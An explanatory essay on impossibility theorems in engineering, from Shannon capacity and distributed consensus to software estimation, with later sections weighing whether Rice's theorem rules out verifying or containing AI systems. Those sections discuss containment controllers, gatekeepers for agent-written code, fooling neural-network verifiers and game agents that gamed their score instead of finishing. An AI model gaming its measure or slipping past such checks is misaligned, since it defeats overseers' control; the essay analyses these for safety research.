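An impossibility theorem may not limit a project if the designer can change the problem. A program that sorts exam marks from 0 to 100 can count how often each mark occurs and write them out in order, without comparing any two. The same approach works with undecidable problems. *The halting problem is overstated* describes a program that runs some arbitrary other program and then performs an illegal operation. The larger program is safe exactly when the other one never stops. No compiler can determine that in every case, but the programmer can delete the illegal operation.

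A final test is whether the theorem gives a number for the case at hand. The argument about sorting shows that a million items require at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, so it would be futile to look for a comparison method that always needs only ten million. Rice's theorem doesn't bound how many of a company's programs a verifier will fail on, or how long the verifier will take on the others.

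These questions aren't votes to add up. If an "unknown" costs nothing, for instance, the compiler's designers don't need to ask about the rest.

### A limit that engineers measure against

Engineers who design modems and mobile networks do take an impossibility theorem seriously. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, measured in bits per second. Some encoding makes errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the capacity, but no encoding does so above it. The positive result was surprising because making errors ever rarer by repeating each message drives the rate towards zero. Shannon showed that better codes avoid this.

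One of Shannon's examples can be checked by hand. A channel carries binary symbols in blocks of seven, and each block arrives either intact or with exactly one symbol flipped. These eight possibilities are equally likely, so the receiver needs three bits to identify which one occurred. That leaves four of the block's seven bits for the message, giving a capacity of 4/7 of a bit per symbol.

A code by Richard Hamming reaches this limit exactly. The sender puts the message in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and sets positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

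| Group | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

If position 6 flips on the way, groups A and B become odd and C stays even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary, so the receiver knows which symbol to correct.

A channel with bandwidth W and ordinary random noise has a capacity of W × log₂(1 + S), where S is the signal's power divided by the noise's. If the bandwidth is 100 megahertz and the signal is 1,023 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is a billion bits per second.

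Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, trace how engineers spent half a century closing the gap to this limit. If one bit in 100,000 may be wrong, sending data without a code takes about six times the minimum power the theorem requires. Turbo codes, introduced in 1993, needed about 17% more than the minimum. A later code came within 1% in simulations, using blocks of ten million symbols. It belonged to a family that Robert Gallager had invented decades earlier and most researchers had forgotten. Shannon's theorem gave engineers a target but no practical way to reach it, because its proof shows only that a randomly chosen code is probably good.

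Engineers can also use Shannon's theorem to judge when to stop improving a system. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 5G cells with strong signals. Traffic in the other direction and control information take up part of the time, leaving a little under 60% for data. After allowing for this, the cells run close to capacity. Using the best possible mix of strong and weak signals instead of a uniform one could save at most another 30% of the power. Shafi and colleagues therefore expect the largest remaining gains to come from more antennas, which can send different data over several paths at once. Adding antennas changes the channel to which Shannon's limit applies, so it doesn't break the limit.

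### Agreement when one computer may fail

Engineers also heed a theorem about computers that must agree on something, such as whether to carry out a bank transfer. By the early 1980s, researchers knew how such computers could reach agreement if messages arrive within a known time. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) says they had argued for years about the case without such a limit. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson settled the dispute in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985).

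In their model, each process (a running program, usually on its own computer) starts with a 0 or a 1. Those that decide must all choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. Every message eventually arrives, but it can take arbitrarily long. At most one process may stop without warning. Since there are no clocks, the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. The theorem is that every deterministic protocol that never lets two processes decide differently has a run in which no process decides.

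A configuration is a snapshot of all the processes and messages in transit. It is "bivalent" if the processes could still end up with either value, depending on the order in which messages arrive. The proof shows that a run can start in a bivalent configuration and keep moving to other bivalent ones forever, so the outcome never becomes fixed.

To show that a bivalent start exists, we assume that the starting values always fix the outcome and derive a contradiction. With three processes, 000 might lead to 0 and 111 to 1. If we change one value at a time, from 000 to 100 to 110 to 111, the outcome switches at some step, although only one process's value has changed. If that process stops before sending anything, the others have the same information in both cases, so they make the same decision in both, which contradicts the switch.

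To stay bivalent, the run must deliver each message at a moment when doing so leaves both outcomes possible. If some message m has no such moment, there must be a point where delivering m at once fixes the outcome as 0, but delivering another message first and then m fixes it as 1. If the two messages go to different processes, their order makes no difference, so the outcome can't be both 0 and 1. If they go to the same process, suppose that process pauses. The others must eventually decide without it, because it might be dead. But it could then wake up and receive the messages in the order that leads to the opposite value, which is also a contradiction.

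So it is always possible to deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still have a bivalent configuration. Repeating this forever produces a run in which every message arrives and no process decides. No process fails in this run, but the possibility that one might is enough to rule out a guarantee that they will decide.

Unlike Turing's theorem, this one applies to the particular protocol an engineer is building, since each protocol has its own endless run. But it depends heavily on its assumptions. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always succeeds if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later. They add that their results don't show that such problems can't be "solved" in practice, and suggest more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement than guaranteed termination.

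Real systems use both timeouts and random delays. In protocols such as Paxos, one computer leads, and if the others receive no messages from it for, say, a second, they start to choose a new leader. The old leader may only be slow, so the protocol requires a majority for each decision, which prevents two leaders from getting different values accepted. They can still block each other. Suppose computer A has a majority's support for round 1, and B starts round 2 before A finishes. The majority now ignores round 1, so A starts round 3, and this can go on forever. A common remedy is for each computer to wait a random time before trying again, which usually gives one of them time to finish.

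A protocol can also use randomness instead of a clock. In Michael Ben-Or's 1983 protocol, processes that see no clear majority toss coins to choose their next value. If five processes all toss, their coins match with probability 1/16, and the chance that they fail to match 100 times in a row is about 0.16%. The endless run still exists, but it has probability zero, like a coin that comes up heads forever. Brooker (2014), in *Distributed Consensus*, calls this beating impossibility "with probability one".

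Engineers still encounter the limit as stalls. Fischer and colleagues point out that every transaction commit protocol that makes no timing assumptions has a "window of vulnerability", when one delayed process can hold up all the others. In the simplest such protocol, a coordinator asks each database whether it can carry out the transaction and then announces the result. A database that has answered "yes" can't go ahead, because another may have answered "no", and it can't cancel, because the coordinator may already have told the others to proceed. If the coordinator crashes at this point, the database has to wait, and the records involved stay locked. Better protocols stall less often, but none can rule stalls out. In November 2020, a partly broken network switch at Cloudflare caused three computers to hold repeated leader elections, and they accepted no changes in the meantime.

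Lynch's 1989 paper *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* asks what such results are good for. In a passage quoted in *310 impossibility proofs*, Lynch observes that developers usually keep trying anyway, because their goals are flexible and they may settle for success with "sufficiently high probability". Because of the theorem, they then have to state more clearly what their system achieves. For Paxos, the accurate claim is that it never gives conflicting answers and that it gives an answer once the network behaves well for long enough.

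### Can a theorem rule out software estimates?

Lewis (2001), in *Large Limits to Software Estimation*, applied an impossibility theorem to the question of how long a software project will take. Lewis was criticizing sales talk such as one handbook's promise of "quality software on time with a set cost everytime". But when Chris Kemerer tested four estimation models on 15 completed projects, their average errors ranged from 85% to more than 700%.

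The argument uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because the shortest program usually has to store them.

No program can compute this length for every text. If one could, a short program could go through all texts in order, find the first whose complexity is over a million bits, and print it. That is a contradiction, because no program of a million bits or fewer can print that text. Computing an estimate that is never too low and at most a fixed margin too high would lead to the same contradiction, because the short program could search for a text whose estimate exceeds a million bits plus the margin.

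Lewis calls an estimate "objective" if it comes from a formal process that different people could follow to the same result. Such a process is an algorithm, so it can't compute the complexity of every program. Because development time depends on the size of the program, Lewis concludes that nobody can predict it objectively. The same goes for productivity, since a team that writes many lines of code may be solving a simple problem at great length. Lewis claims only that estimates depend on judgement, not that they are useless.

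The weak step in the argument is applying the theorem to the program a team will write, because the theorem concerns only the shortest possible program, and teams don't write that. Lewis even cites an experiment in which programs written in the same language to the same specification differed tenfold in length. A company can predict the size of its next online shop from its last ten without knowing how short the code could be.

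Lewis objects that nobody can know how good an estimate of complexity is, because the true value is unknowable. But companies want to know the development time, which they can measure when the project ends. Lewis also recommends choosing estimators by how well they work in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that objective prediction is impossible.

The proof also concerns an estimator that works for every program. Lewis concedes that an estimator could work for a limited class of programs, or for all programs up to some useful size, because the theorem contains unknown constants. For the same reason, the theorem gives no minimum error for any actual project. It does refute a literal promise of guaranteed accuracy for every possible program, but customers already had better reasons to distrust such promises.

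Another of Lewis's points is sound and doesn't depend on the theorem. A small function may take a few hours to write, or many years if it requires solving an open mathematical problem. This is a practical pitfall for teams doing something new, and experienced programmers know a milder version, in which a part that looked trivial takes longer than all the rest.

The replies to Lewis were mostly informal. ShyK (2004), in *Software Sizing, Estimation and Function Points*, objects that Lewis rules out a method that is always exactly right, whereas real estimates only need to be close reasonably often. A reader answered that an objective estimate needn't be exact. The reader is right about Lewis's position, which also covers approximate estimates, but wrong about whether that position matters to a company that only needs to be close most of the time.

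ShyK also summarises Magne Jørgensen's empirical research on estimation, whose findings do not follow from a theorem about shortest programs. Experts did better than formal models when they knew important facts that the models left out, and models did better when uncertainty was high. Experts were also more easily misled by irrelevant information.

In the 2002 Slashdot discussion *Are There Limits to Software Estimation?*, a programmer on a nine-year-old project reported that its estimates had become fairly reliable. Designers rated the complexity of each change, and a computer converted the ratings into hours. The programmer concluded that a human can work out complexity but no algorithm can. That overrates people, who can't find the shortest program in general either. The ratings work because they don't require finding it. *Quantification of Structural Information* (Heering, 2003) reports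 that Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on late software projects, named estimation as one of three great challenges for computer science, so he evidently considered it an open problem rather than an impossible one.

*Formally Unsolvable Problems in Software Engineering*, an earlier draft by Lewis, extended the argument to verification. A specification that fixes a program's behaviour completely must be about as complex as the shortest program for the task, because one could run the specification itself by trying every possible output until one fits. Lewis therefore questions how anyone can know that the specification is right. The complexity bound is correct, but again it concerns the shortest program, which may be too slow to use. A commenter on *The halting problem is overstated* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours.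 The rules take a few lines, while fast programs for it use elaborate tricks. Checking such a program against the rules is worthwhile because the rules are so much easier to read. Lewis grants that a specification may be easier to understand than the program, which greatly weakens the objection.

### Confidence instead of guarantees

In *Solving the Unsolvable* (2011), Moshe Vardi argues from the success of the termination prover Terminator that computer scientists should reconsider what unsolvability means. He says most real programs that stop do so "for rather simple reasons", because programmers almost never think of deep reasons for a program to stop. In his view, engineering provides confidence rather than mathematical guarantees, so engineers don't need to solve the halting problem and should give up their "unsolvability phobia".

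This is good advice about whether to build a tool. Turing's theorem was never a reason not to try, and the researchers who tried found real bugs in Windows drivers. The advice is less helpful for deciding how far to rely on the tool afterwards, because typical programs may stop for simple reasons, but an attacker can write one that doesn't. Vardi's contrast between guarantees and confidence is too sharp. It is uncertain beforehand whether a sound termination prover will succeed, but when it does, it guarantees that the program, as modelled, will stop.

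*Solved, For All Practical Purposes*, a reply published in Communications of the ACM, agrees with Vardi and adds that the undecidability proof relies on a program examining itself, a situation with no practical relevance. That description fits the contrary program, but the Goldbach program doesn't examine itself, and nobody knows whether it stops.

The six questions don't always give a clear answer either. The same failure can be theoretical for one user and practical for another. If a program fails on one input in a billion, someone who runs it a hundred times a day will probably never notice, but a service that handles ten billion requests a day will have about ten failures, even without an attacker. An "unknown" result can also affect some people more than others. When the Linux kernel rejects a safe eBPF program, the owner of the machine loses little, but the programmer has to rewrite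 the program.

The questions are least helpful when a tool runs out of time on ordinary code, because no theorem shows that this particular code is hard. Vardi (2010), writing about SAT, asked for a richer complexity theory that would explain why some problems are easy as well as why others are hard. Without such a theory, a team has to try a verifier on part of its code to learn whether the verifier can handle the code.

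## Does Rice's theorem show that AI systems cannot be verified?

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that decides, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Several papers come close to concluding that it does. Large AI systems are very hard to verify mainly because nobody designed their inner workings step by step and nobody has a precise definition of harm.

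### A program that does harm if another one stops

The best-known argument of this kind concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. Suppose that `harm(R, D)` always correctly reports whether program R harms anyone when it runs on input D. Then consider this program, which takes another program T and an input I for it:

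```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

`harm_humans` stands for some fixed harmful action. T runs in isolation, so running it harms nobody. `halt_harm` therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, so we could use `harm` to determine whether T halts. No algorithm decides the halting problem, so `harm` can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a controller can block it whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. To apply the proof to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine, takes the state of the world as input and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that we can at best hope for "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

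This conclusion doesn't follow if the controller can answer "unknown". A controller can refuse to run anything it can't prove harmless. It will then block some harmless programs, but it will never let a harmful one through. The theorem rules out only a controller that avoids both kinds of mistake. A controller could also let `halt_harm` run and block its call to `harm_humans`. This requires no prediction, but the controller must be able to recognise a harmful action.

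Alfonseca and colleagues also compare inspecting a superintelligence with the busy beaver problem, and mention about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had determined whether they halt. Researchers have since determined this for all of them.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to verify only particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The response adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

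The first point is right but needs a qualification, because `halt_harm` is itself a particular program, and no algorithm predicts what it will do on every input. However, a developer deciding whether to release it would ask whether it is harmless on all inputs. It isn't, because it does harm whenever T stops immediately, so a verifier can reject `halt_harm` without solving the halting problem.

The second point is weaker now, because AI agents routinely write and run programs. But a system that runs any program it receives can still be verified. The seL4 kernel runs whatever programs its users load, and its proof holds regardless of what those programs do, because the proof covers how the kernel handles every possible request.

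Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must decide which of an AI agent's programs may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take as long as it likes, but it needs evidence that a computer can check in a finite time. Whether it can get such evidence depends on the rule:

| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
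|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A program that breaks the first rule does so at a specific step, so the gatekeeper can detect the violation by running the program. To test the second rule, the gatekeeper can run the program with two different secrets and compare the results. If one run publishes a word and the other publishes nothing, the second may just be slow, so waiting never proves that the program leaks. Under the third rule, a late answer may still arrive, and an answer to one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next.

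A time limit makes all three rules checkable, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the hard cases come from adversaries and are not typical. However, random programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent writes, and an agent might well be an adversary.

The gatekeeper, though, only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and excludes every program it must refuse. It can allow or refuse the rest. Whether such a list exists depends on which programs it must allow. If the only programs it must allow are those that come with a valid proof of safety, it can just check the proof.

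Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a similar recommendation. Once systems' descriptions are complex enough, any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some that comply with a policy, so Hasan suggests supplying a proof with each case. This is becoming practical for the ordinary code that agents write, because AI can now produce very long proofs about it.

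### Does the theorem cover being "contained" or "moral"?

Besides their own proof, Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which they say covers "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine. They leave out the condition that the property must be semantic, meaning it must be about what the program computes.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that being contained or moral fails this condition, because two programs can compute the same function while only one has the property. For example, two programs may always give the same output, but one briefly writes a secret into its memory and then erases it. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret, so only the other program is contained. Similarly, suppose a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren has one second to avoid a cliff. Two programs may choose the same manoeuvre, but if one takes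 a minute to do so, the children die. Fox presents part of this as conjecture, because "contained" and "moral" have no agreed definitions.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to such properties, but they may still be undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. For example, the property "always stops, and contains the word 'safe' in its text" isn't semantic. But we can add the word to any program as a comment, so an algorithm that decides this property would also decide whether programs always stop. The objection also doesn't affect the `halt_harm` proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. If there is some way to run T without leaking anything, we can write a program that runs T that way and then publishes a secret. This program is contained exactly when T never stops.

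A speed requirement makes the problem decidable if it sets a fixed time limit. A program that must always answer within one second can read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check. If the program may take longer on longer inputs, the problem is undecidable, because the program could count T's steps, as the adder `add_T` did, and give a harmful answer only if T has stopped.

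### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses the wider question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He objects that researchers work on this problem although nobody has shown that it can be solved. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for complete safety, arguing that partial safety means nothing when humanity's existence is at stake.

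Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it has worked out that the passenger could use some exercise.

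According to Yampolskiy, none of these offers both safety and control. Explicit control fails on the order "Disobey!", because the machine disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Delegated control leaves every decision to the AI. The two kinds in between give up some safety for control or some control for safety. Malicious users add to the problem, since an AI that refuses their orders limits what everyone else can tell it to do. Yampolskiy supports this argument with impossibility results from control theory and other fields.

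The "Disobey!" paradox shows only that no machine can carry out every order. A car that answers "Disobey!" with an error message can still stop whenever a passenger tells it to. Safety and control do conflict, because people sometimes give dangerous orders, but they would conflict even if we could decide the halting problem.

No engineered system, not even verified software, meets the demand for complete certainty. Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence, unlike other systems, could end humanity. That is a good reason to demand very strong evidence, or not to build it, but it doesn't show that strong evidence is impossible to get. Yampolskiy grants that developers can fully verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. Verification may become hopeless somewhere between that program and a superintelligence, but no theorem shows where.

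In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that perfect alignment, meaning that an AI always acts in line with human values, is mathematically unattainable. They suggest letting many AI agents with different goals keep each other in check. In their experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics, and openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. Diversity may be useful, but the theorems are not a reason to prefer it, because a group of agents is also a program and its behaviour is just as undecidable in general as a single agent's.

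### Building only systems that halt

Developers could avoid undecidability that comes from the halting problem by building only systems that always halt, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A standard neural network always halts because it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. If the input has L bits, we could in principle run the network on all 2^L inputs and check every output, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10^236 possible inputs.

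An agent that calls a language model in a loop can lose the guarantee of halting, because nothing ensures that the loop will end. A counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues also suggest making the system's reward fall over time, so that stopping eventually becomes the better option. This works only if the system pursues that reward, which training doesn't ensure.

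The paper suggests that halting makes a system's other properties decidable, but `add_T` is a counterexample. The check on neural networks is possible because they have a fixed input size as well as halting. A system can also do a lot of harm before it halts, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment.

Their proposal for a filter is more useful. A separate function checks each output of the network and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. For example, a filter on an insulin pump could reduce any excessive dose to a safe maximum. We could then prove, without knowing anything about the network, that no dose exceeds the maximum. But the filter has to check the right thing. A hundred permitted doses in an hour could kill the patient, so it must also limit the total. Some systems also have no safe default, such as a car travelling at speed,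 where doing nothing is not a safe option.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a guarantee of halting covers only one fixed system, while an advanced AI might rewrite itself. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will remain safe after its next modification. It concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting guarantee.

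That conclusion again mistakes a limit on verifying all systems for a limit on verifying each one. Even if the network in the insulin pump retrained itself every night, the limit on doses would hold as long as the network couldn't alter the filter. The Löbian obstacle affects systems that must approve replacements for their own checker, so a fixed filter avoids it. Gumbau Mezquita also uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm decides which logical statements hold in every finite structure. Questions about all finite systems at once can therefore be undecidable, but the paper accepts that any single finite system is decidable.

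### Networks are trained, not written

CSER's reply depends on engineers choosing programs they can reason about. Ordinary code is often verifiable because its author had some reason to expect it to work, and a tool can try to rediscover that reason. Nobody has such a reason for the individual numbers in a neural network. Training usually starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them slightly until the network performs well on its examples. The network may work very well without anyone knowing why, so the reply doesn't by itself apply to trained networks.

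Fox, who otherwise defends the possibility of proof, sees this problem too. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if we had to control an intelligent machine that somebody handed to us, "we would be toast". Russell thought we were better off than that because we decide what to build. Fox worries that developers give up this advantage when they build networks they don't understand, since they might as well have been handed the machine.

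In one online discussion, both sides agreed that if Rice's theorem ruled out verified AI, it would also rule out writing a calculator, but they disagreed about what follows for AI. One participant argued that verification works only alongside design, so it is pointless to train a huge opaque network and then try to verify it. Another replied that this was project-management advice and had little to do with the theorem. A neural network isn't an arbitrary program, and a verifier could use its regular structure.

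The second participant is right about the theorem, which applies equally to trained and written programs. But the first participant's account fits most of the successes of verification so far. The developers of seL4 wrote the kernel with its proof in mind, and the train controller was feasible to verify because its parts were mostly independent. A network's layers are regular in form, but nothing in training makes them do separate jobs that a verifier could check one at a time.

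### What can anyone prove about a neural network?

Many networks are built from units that output either their input or 0, whichever is larger. Here is a network with two of them, where x is between −1 and 1:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
y = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1. A tool that tracks ranges computes that a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. It returns "unknown" because it doesn't account for the fact that a and b can't both be positive. We can complete the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x is at least 0, then y = x, and if x is negative, then y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1. But a network with n units can have up to 2^n cases.

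In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete, like SAT, to decide whether a network of this kind can violate a property expressed by linear inequalities. They nevertheless verified properties of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that the network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 units, so it could have up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Their tool could rule out most of these without examining them one by one, though some checks took hours.

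Later tools compute tighter ranges and can handle much larger networks. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The properties at this size are narrow, typically that slightly changing some pixels in a given picture can't change the network's label for it. Such a proof doesn't cover other pictures or show that the label is correct. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds, and researchers have used the difference to build networks that fool a verifier.

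The largest language models have at least hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody seems to have proved that one of them never gives a harmful answer. A proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, so the number of possible prompts isn't the main obstacle. But the ranges a tool computes tend to get looser with every layer, as they did in the small example, and splitting them into cases quickly takes too much computation. Anyone attempting the proof would also need a formula that defines "harmful".

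### What counts as harm?

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues treats `harm_humans` as a ready-made instruction. In a passage that Fox quotes, the philosopher Derek Leben asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property is harm, and how likely an injury must be before it counts. Any action could lead to harm, so a machine that had to avoid every risk of harm could do nothing.

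An agreed definition still wouldn't be enough, because the consequences of an output depend on the world outside the program. The same facts about household chemicals can help one reader clean a bathroom safely and another make a poisonous gas. To prove an answer harmless, we would need an accurate model of the people who read it. Developers often use a simpler measure instead, and the system may then satisfy the measure without doing what they wanted. Melo and colleagues mention game-playing agents that were supposed to finish a game but collected more points by not finishing it. Even a valid proof that such an agent maximises its score wouldn't show that it does what its developers wanted.

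The aircraft networks were easier to specify because their designers could describe danger in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Developers can also write precise specifications for the ordinary software around a language model. They could prove, for instance, that an agent can't send an email until a person has approved it, whatever text the model produces. That proof wouldn't show that the person will notice a harmful email before approving it.
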